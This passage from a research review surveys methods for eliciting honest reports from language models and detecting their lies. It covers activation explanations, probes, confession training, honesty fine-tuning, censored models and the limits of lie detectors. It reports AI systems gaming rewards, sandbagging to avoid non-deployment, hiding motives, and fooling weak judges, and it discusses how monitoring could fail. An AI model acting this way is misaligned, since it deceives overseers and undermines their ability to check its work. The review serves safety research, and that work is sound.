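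It is also unclear how much of this information came from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fictional study and might have added that knowledge itself. If it did, the clue would still be useful to an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence that the motive was active when the model wrote a particular recipe.

### Changing behaviour by editing an explanation

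If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing that thing should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, the NLA's explanation indicated that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the explanation's references to rabbits with references to mice and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Claude's activations at that point.

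This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common new endings. Some lines were strange, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The planned rhyme may also be stored at other layers or in the activations of other words, where the edit had no effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the desired answer out of the explanation. The user asked Claude for a random odd number, but Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference to Claude's activations, odd answers became much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation had captured Claude's belief about the reward. The behaviour was fragile, though, and they had trouble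 reproducing the preference for even numbers on the public version of the model.

### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the model's input text. An explanation of the couplet, for example, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several nearby words. They therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and try to confirm important findings by other means.

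*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the NLAs' explanations had no support in the text or contradicted it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. The explanations were still useful, since a model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Checking claims against the text may also be too harsh on some of them, because a claim that correctly describes something the model inferred counts as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it.

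More training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased.

One problem is that the loss ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation vector of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Without an explanation, any guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2. An explanation that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, which cancel out, so the best average error is still 2 and the verbaliser gets no reward for the explanation. Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, therefore gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between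 up and right, an explanation that rules out up now improves the reconstruction. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims, but it still doesn't directly reward the verbaliser for being right about the text.

### Why good reconstruction does not prove a faithful description

A false statement can help the reconstructor as much as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where the NLA produced a false claim that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. The chronicle's name still helps the reconstructor find the right activations because it is a good clue to the text's subject. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation vector, not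 that it correctly describes what the activations do. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case where reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim. Paraphrasing a false claim wouldn't reveal this problem, because the paraphrase keeps the same misleading clue.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from explanations worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to establish whether any one claim was true. Claims about the text can at least be checked against the text, but there is nothing similar for checking a claim about what a model believes.

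The experiments with edited explanations help here, though Šekrst and Geld think they support a weaker conclusion. Adding the "penalty" vector may have had the same effect as a written instruction that even numbers would be penalised. That would show that this part of the activations influences the answer, but not that it was a belief about the reward. The results on test awareness are open to a similar doubt. If the activations reflected only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark, making the prompt more realistic would still lower the measure.

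Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which Claude answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers suspected that it first identified the state as Texas. They replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. If their account had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have changed the answer in this way. The main findings from the Opus 4.6 audit also had outside support, including the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. But such checks take a lot of work, and most of the explanations an auditor reads will never be checked this way.

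A reassuring set of explanations is harder to interpret than an alarming one, because the explanations can miss information. An NLA reads only one layer, and its explanations leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance in that layer unexplained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

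### Monitoring activations in 2026

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have relied on this text to catch misconduct. The text is becoming less informative because more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

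This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. For years it mainly tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. It also investigates misconduct by Claude models, and the findings often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

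Translating activations into text has been easier, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. NLAs in particular also take too much compute to run on everything. They write about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so it is impractical to use them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

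Probes take little enough compute to run constantly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) reported a clear signal in models' activations when the models exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and described probes that detect it in real time. A developer could use probes like these to screen all of a model's work, then apply slower tools to whatever the probes flag, but anything the probes miss would never reach the slower tools.

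## The view that models can be trained to report honestly

Developers need probes and activation oracles only when a model won't report what it knows. More optimistic researchers think training can make models report it. They argue that models often give dishonest answers because training rewarded them, for instance when a confident guess scored higher than an admission of doubt. A developer could change the rewards so that an honest report scores highest, or question the model in a setting where it has nothing to gain from lying.

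The owner of a large program might have a model search the code for security holes, then ask it for a separate report on how thorough the search was. If the report can't lower the model's score for the search, the model has less reason to exaggerate.

### Training on unrelated examples of honesty

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of methods for making models honest and detecting their lies. Its researchers tested the methods on 32 model organisms with different forms of dishonesty. In three of the five test settings, the models had learned to lie through training, and in the other two, the prompt gave them a reason to lie.

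The most effective method was fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, on subjects unrelated to the tests. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, this raised the average share of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65 percent. Training on honest answers about other subjects therefore made a model lie less about a subject it had learned to lie about, but even with the added prompts, more than a third of the answers were still not honest.

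Honesty training has to include situations where the model would otherwise lie. If a model already says that elephants are larger than mice, rewarding it for saying so won't make it more honest elsewhere.

Anthropic's researchers also tried reserving a marked part of the output for honest statements, hoping that lying in ordinary answers would not spread to it. This worked no better than making the model more honest in general. Models that had learned to lie in ordinary answers repeated those lies in the marked part.

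*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports better results from only 770 training examples. In each one, the model answers a factual question, falsely about half the time, and then replies honestly when asked whether it lied. The researchers then gave models secret objectives in their instructions, had them carry out tasks, and questioned them afterwards. They scored the replies with F1, which is high only if a model admits to most of its real objectives and rarely admits to objectives it doesn't have. GPT-4.1 scored 0 before training and 0.98 after. On four tasks, the trained models revealed 28 to 100 percent of the details of their objectives, though they kept pursuing those objectives.

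The model could read these objectives in its prompt, and a goal acquired in training might be harder to report. Chaurasia, Tan and Li also found in *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the method leads a model to make more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training examples.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids such side effects by putting an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its normal work. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a similar adapter that gets a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. It also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways. In the November comparison, however, training a separate honest persona had done worse than simple fine-tuning and prompting.

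### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get models to admit when they break instructions or take shortcuts. After answering, the model is prompted for a confession. In it, the model lists every requirement the answer should have met, stated or unstated, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for the task and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

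*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning with a hard programming problem. A genuine solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling them, so training favours the trick. Suppose the trick works and earns 1 point. In the confession, a false denial has a 50 percent chance of earning a second point. An honest admission has a better chance, say 90 percent, because the model can show exactly how it cheated and the judge only has to check that. The table compares the expected totals when an admission cancels the first point and when the developer scores the two outputs separately.

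| Confession | If an admission cancels the first point | If the scores are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the trick | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Denies the trick | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

When the answer and the confession are scored separately, the model scores best by admitting that it tricked the judge, even though the judge is easy to fool. OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, for example alternating between 12 and 18. It learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the training caused.

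The main experiment ran a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tests designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehaviour. On average, in 4.4 percent of cases the model failed to comply with its instructions and then did not confess. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model complied. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for instance, it would have left 22 percent of its misbehaviour unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

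GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training and found little change in cases without bad behaviour. In cases with bad behaviour, the trained model was more likely to report a definite failure and less likely to say it was unsure. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions before or after the original training, so the model may have become more thorough rather than more honest.

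Results appeared to get worse on one test, which checked for deliberate underperformance. The model was told that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these cases as borderline, but the motive may matter more to an overseer than the wrong answers.

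A confession is also limited to what the request covers. A model's written reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, and in many of OpenAI's comparisons a monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning. But confessions remained effective when the model wrote no reasoning. Because the judge needs no correct labels, developers could also add confession training to all of a model's reinforcement learning, not only to special safety exercises. OpenAI describes its experiments as a small-scale proof of concept and acknowledges that confessions report bad behaviour without preventing it.

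### Denials that are hard to check

The argument for confessions depends on an admission being more likely than a lie to satisfy the judge. A critic in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* thinks this is probably true now but won't remain true for long. If a model falsely reports that everything is fine, or admits only to something trivial, checking the confession is as hard as checking the original answer.

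Suppose the model finds a hole in the owner's program and leaves it out of its report. Its confession could state that it reported everything it found, and the judge would have to search the program to prove otherwise. If such a denial satisfied the judge 95 percent of the time and an admission only 90 percent, the denial would get a higher average score. Separating the scores removes the penalty for admitting misconduct, but it doesn't make the judge better at recognising a false denial.

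The critic accepts that confession training can help while models are bad at predicting which lies will be caught, and that it may get them to admit problems a person would have missed. But a more capable model might predict the judge's verdict well enough to lie only when the lie would succeed. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem is based on this possibility.

### Models that censor what they know

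Much of the research on honesty uses models that researchers have made dishonest. Their dishonesty may be unusually narrow and easy to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, also show that such models often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects. Qwen3 models often refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, or make false claims about them. They occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge.

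The researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test. To establish the facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these subjects, and kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another company's model. This left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about the symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts include candles and the image of "Tank Man".

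Casademunt and colleagues then tried to recover these facts from Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. These are some of the methods they tried:

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty fine-tuning | Trained the model on honest replies and admissions about other subjects | Effective for both models, and recovered by far the most facts from the smaller one |
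| Worked examples | Put 16 of the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions before the real question | Effective for both models |
| Plain text completion | Removed the chat format and wrote a script in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official line, then let the model continue as an "Unbiased AI" | Among the most effective methods |
| Starting the model's reply | Wrote the first words of the answer for the model to continue | Recovered more facts, but the smaller model also made more false claims |
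| Starting a user's message | Had the model continue a message from the user | Less honest than asking directly |

The last method had worked well in earlier research on models trained to keep a secret, so success with such models may not carry over to models whose dishonesty comes from ordinary development.

The largest gain came from fine-tuning the smaller model. The researchers asked it each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. Fine-tuning raised the share of facts recovered from 26 percent to 73 percent. The training data did not mention the censored subjects, so the model must have already known the recovered facts. Some of the remaining 27 percent may be facts that a model of its size never learned, since the list came from a different model.

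Pooling ten answers suits an investigator better than an ordinary user, who usually reads only one. No method eliminated false answers, and the plain text completions often included falsehoods as examples of what a censored model would say.

The gains are also not all due to honesty. Worked examples helped even when they were random conversations unrelated to truthfulness, perhaps because filling the context with other material weakens the effect of the model's censorship training. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data helped too, though less than fine-tuning on honest replies. Africa and Pfau (2026) report a more troubling comparison in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*. They trained a Qwen model on its own reasoning about whether blog posts were by men or women, with right conclusions in some versions and wrong ones in others. Both kinds of training reduced the official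 framing on the censorship questions by about 14 percentage points. An improvement after honesty training may therefore come partly from the extra training, whatever its content.

Casademunt and colleagues tested only worked examples and plain text completion on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Both methods clearly increased the number of facts the models stated and reduced refusals and false claims. Censorship training seems fairly shallow in these models, which helps investigators. The methods might not work as well on a model with a stronger reason to conceal something.

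### Asking a model whether it lied

The censored models could often recognise their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, the model did nearly as well as uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. This score excludes partly right answers, which are harder to judge. Asking a model directly about its last response was less reliable. Qwen3-32B admitted to most falsehoods but also wrongly confessed to more true answers, and the smaller model confessed to true answers more often than to false ones.

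In Anthropic's November comparison, asking models to classify their own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82. Using a model with honesty training as the classifier raised this only to 0.88, and more elaborate methods, including truth probes, did worse than simply asking. If asking already works this well, a developer might expect training on many known lies to produce an excellent detector.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested that idea at Anthropic in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to produce lies. In one, a chess program learns that its developers will delete it if it plays too well, then chooses a worse move and defends it. In another, worked examples teach a model that a star marks the right answer. The model picks a wrong answer with a star beside it, then justifies the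 choice without mentioning the star.

Researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the lie types, and tested them on the other half. On the lie types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor more varied examples closed the gap.

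Transfer seemed to depend on how similar the lies looked. Training the detectors on models that falsely denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters helped them catch the chess lies, which also involve pretending to be less capable. Training on factual lies did not help them catch lies told while playing a role. The detectors had apparently learned what each type of lie looks like rather than what the types have in common.

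Larger models often did better with no special training. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, while the smallest models did little better than guessing. As in the censorship study, models were better at judging a transcript when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when asked about itself.

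They also suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. If the star influenced the choice but the part of the network that writes explanations never received that information, the model isn't hiding anything, and training on its answers can't teach it to report the star's influence. This might explain why the models in *Spilling the Beans* improved so much more. Their objectives were written in their instructions, so they had access to the information they had to report.

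The labels are uncertain. GPT-5 reviewed the original labels and changed about a quarter of them, which shows how hard it can be to separate a lie from confusion. The largest model's near-perfect scores may also partly reflect agreement with GPT-5, if both make the same mistakes about what counts as a lie. In some settings the model was openly instructed to lie, so anyone who could read the whole transcript could easily have detected the lie.

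### Scientist AI

All of these methods start with a model that learned to imitate people and then to satisfy evaluators. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a different kind of system, which they call Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would only explain and predict. One part would propose theories to account for the available data, and another would use the theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bayes' rule determines how much weight each theory gets:

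P(theory, given the data) is proportional to P(theory) × P(data, given the theory)

The system would treat "someone said X" and "X is true" as separate claims. A sentence in its training data is evidence that somebody wrote it, and the system has to work out why. Suppose one in ten programs has a security hole, and reviewers approve every program without a hole and 80 percent of those with one. Before examining a program, the system should assign a 90 percent probability to its being safe and 98 percent to reviewers approving it. If it then finds a hole, the first probability drops to zero but the second drops only to 80 percent, so an evaluation simulator would still answer "safe".

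One objection is that Scientist AI must also learn from fallible people, so it could become an evaluation simulator and take "true" to mean "what these people accept". Bengio and colleagues propose treating human judgements as evidence to explain rather than as verdicts to copy. The system can then consider both the theory that the programs reviewers approve are safe and the theory that reviewers overlook a certain kind of hole. It should keep both until the evidence favours one, and state its uncertainty in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues also expect its probabilities to become more accurate with more computing power.

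This answer is convincing when there is evidence other than human opinion, such as the code here. It is weaker when both meanings of "true" fit all the data equally well. The choice between them then depends on the probabilities the system initially assigned to its theories, and its designers would need a way to make those probabilities favour the right meaning. The exact calculation is also far too large to do, so a trained neural network would have to approximate it. On questions unlike its training data, that network's errors could be as hard to notice as an ordinary model's.

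## Do these methods find truth or some other feature?

Searching for consistent answers only makes sense if a model has something like beliefs, and if a method that scores well has found those beliefs rather than another feature that usually goes along with truth. Suppose a probe indicates that a large program has no security hole. It might have found what the model worked out about the code, or it might have found what reviewers would conclude, as an evaluation simulator would. A good score on ordinary tests doesn't show which.

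The five views disagree on this question. Supporters of consistency rely on truth being one of the most prominent patterns in a model. Researchers who train probes on labelled statements can rely on a fainter pattern, because the labels can direct the probe to it, but that pattern must still hold for subjects without labels. Sceptics expect the model to represent other people's opinions as well, and think a method could easily find those instead.

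### A probe that learned Alice's opinion

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a pattern that gives opposite answers confident probabilities adding up to 1. They tested it on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each prompt contained a film review and ended by calling it positive or negative, and the CCS probe usually learned which label was right.

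The researchers then added a character named Alice to the prompt, describing her as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copied. Each review came with Alice's opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews themselves.

The CCS loss is the same for both. Suppose a review is positive and Alice thinks it is negative. A probe for truth gives "positive" a probability of 1 and "negative" 0, while a probe for Alice's opinion gives them 0 and 1. In each case the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is 0. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds for any feature that divides the questions into two groups. If h is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the probe sets p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, and then:

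loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

They also prove that, if the loss formula treats high and low probabilities alike, a CCS probe can be converted into a probe for any other binary feature without changing the loss. The conversion subtracts both of the probe's probabilities from 1 on each question where its answer differs from the feature.

These theorems show that the wrong probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe could represent them all. Which probe training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this by ending each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the last word perfectly.

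Nobody would build a real dataset like that, so another experiment left the opinion unstated. The model had to identify the topic of a text after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. She got those wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. The probes did well on other topics, so they weren't failing in general. Two simpler unsupervised methods were still accurate on companies, although the activations showed a similar split.

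Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film experiment may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one earlier in the prompt, rather than tracking Alice's opinion. Such a match would still be a feature other than truth, but finding it would be weaker evidence that models represent a character's beliefs in the same way as their own.

A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. The unsupervised methods had found a more prominent feature instead.

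Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, suggested in 2022 that only a few features behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be long. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Many of these beliefs are about as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency rules may not exclude them.

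### Accurate probes that do not find beliefs

Labels help, but they bring a different problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. They then tested the probes on statements about scientific facts and on negated statements of the same kind, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

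| Test statements | What the probes trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Statements on other subjects | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Statements on other subjects | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | The same, plus the original facts and negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

If a probe had found truth, adding one word would not make it do worse than guessing. CCS did no better on plain sentences and their negations. Its loss was low, but its accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent, where 50 is the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers tested, the probes gave sentences without a "not" an average probability of at least 0.97 and sentences with one at most 0.04. They had learned to detect the negation, even though CCS includes a step that should remove that signal.

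More varied training data would probably fix this failure. Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem would remain, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of. For these statements, "true" nearly always coincides with "true and commonly believed", "easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists". The properties no longer coincide for disputed or undiscovered facts, which people can't label but most want to ask about.

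Consistency does not separate these properties either. For any statement x:

P(x is true and commonly believed) + P(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

A probe satisfies the rule for negations perfectly if the probabilities it gives to each statement and its opposite add up to 1. A probe that tracks what people already accept as true could do this as well as one that tracks what is true.

A probe can be accurate without having found a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and wouldn't buy shares based on them. Similarly, a probe might combine information in the model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

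None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict the next word can't have them. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so is useful. A model may do the same, and Levinstein and Herrmann regard this as a question for experiments.

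### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed four standards for such experiments to test. On their account, the better a representation meets these standards, the more like a belief it is.

| Standard | What it requires | Why it is not enough alone, or is hard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Other properties coincide with truth on settled questions |
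| Coherence | It stays consistent when a statement is negated, reworded or combined with others | Many other features are just as coherent |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works for every subject | Truth sometimes appears in different directions even for closely related statements |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Nobody fully understands how a model decides what to write |

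The wrong uncle's reversed forecasts fail the standard of use. Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and observing what the model does. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. The experiments that changed "reward" to "penalty" in Claude's activations tested for use in this way. Such tests are harder to interpret when a model might be lying, because honest and deceptive models both rely on true beliefs but do different things with them.

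Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy among their four standards even though a model can have false beliefs. They compare finding a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and only then can discover where the speaker is mistaken. They think that describing a model as having beliefs would not be very useful if none of its representations met the four standards to a reasonable degree.

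The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. But Canavan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao and others in which probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions.

### Three harder tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes*, Canavan and colleagues argue that researchers tend to test these methods on unusually favourable data, in which truth is the most prominent feature, half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without each of these advantages.

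Every method started with the same materials: difficult examples without labels, easy examples with labels, and a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Some methods, including bootstrapping, only prompted the model. Bootstrapping uses the model's earlier answers as examples for later ones. Other methods trained probes without labels, using either CCS or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. An easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would recognise truth elsewhere.

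These methods may pick up a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth. In one test, the model had to choose the more correct of two solutions to a school maths problem. When the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The drop seems to depend on how much the feature stands out to the model.

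A more natural test used comments from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each comment was labeled as correct or incorrect and as left- or right-leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. Every method did well when the prompt was about political leaning, but when it was about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than correctness. Similarly, when the prompt was about whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, most methods identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones.

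**Unbalanced examples.** An owner looking for malicious commands on a computer may have thousands of safe examples and no malicious ones. CCS should struggle with such data because it subtracts each group's average activations. If every claim is false, all the "Yes" texts are false and all the "No" texts are true, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth. Yet on maths problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, though they did significantly worse when all were right.

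The methods did worse on a more realistic task, distinguishing safe sequences of ten commands from sequences that downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model and 0.67 with the smaller one. The probe never used the unbalanced examples, so they couldn't bias it.

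**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this by how much of the spread in scores came from the maths:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores ÷ variance of all the scores

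The formula gives both kinds of question equal weight. If the two sets of scores have the same average and variance, relative confidence is 50 percent. If the maths scores have a variance of 4 and the opinions only 0.25, it is 94 percent. Every method without labels for the task scored below 60 percent, so they were about as confident about politics as about arithmetic, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. According to a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, while some other methods had only learned to separate maths from politics.

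### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was ensembling, which combined up to 256 probes in the hope that some would track truth even if the most prominent one didn't. They weighted the probes either by whether they agreed with the rest or by how well they did on the easy labelled questions. The second was to train a single probe on a mixture of the CCS loss for the hard questions and ordinary labels for the easy ones, so that the labels might rule out the wrong features.

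Ensembling and bootstrapping both sometimes helped. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed fact more than political leaning on the PolitiFact comments. The same ensembles failed on the comments from news sites, where only bootstrapping succeeded. A developer without the right answers would not have known which method to choose for which task. No method, old or new, reliably did well on any of the three challenges.

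As in the original work on CCS, the researchers used the right answers to choose which of a probe's two groups to call true, which favored the methods being tested. They didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, so their results provide little direct evidence about Internal Coherence Maximization in its usual form. They also didn't test models that deliberately interfere with the search. The mix of arithmetic and political opinions was also artificial, and made it easy for a method to sort the examples by where they came from.

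Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. A probe that had learned the wrong feature would still give confident results, and people would use these methods where they have no right answers to check against, for example to find AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss.

### Whether the lying models were lying

Test cases for lie detectors have the same problem, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker disbelieves it. Researchers can train a model to claim that the sky is green, but the model may come to believe this, or may repeat it as a reflex without representing the sky's colour at all. A detector that found no lie would then be right, but the researchers would count its answer as a failure.

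Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of public model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The researchers who built some of them had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The better cases included models that assume the user is a man, or a woman, and deny knowing the user's gender. But one trained to assume the user is a woman assumed a man in 23 percent of new situations.

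The underlying model can also misreport its own behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, which many of these experiments use, reported having four hidden behaviours in response to 17.5 to 20 percent of questions about them, although nobody had trained it to have any. Two newer Qwen models did so for at most 2.5 percent.

The team therefore built 13 new models from those two Qwen models, each with 27 billion parameters. Some assumed the user's gender, some deliberately failed maths questions asked in English, and others had habits such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety. All wrote out their reasoning before answering. To make each one, the researchers put the hidden behaviour in the model's instructions, collected its reasoning and answers, and kept only the examples where the reasoning clearly contained the belief. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples with the instructions removed.

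Since this training also shaped the written reasoning, the researchers looked for the belief in situations unlike the training examples. For instance, they asked for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Versions of the older Qwen model trained to assume a gender acted on that assumption in 60 percent of such cases, and versions of the newer one did so in 78 percent. The maths models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94 percent of new maths questions. These results are evidence of use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, though the researchers ran these tests only for the gender and maths models.

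### How the detectors did

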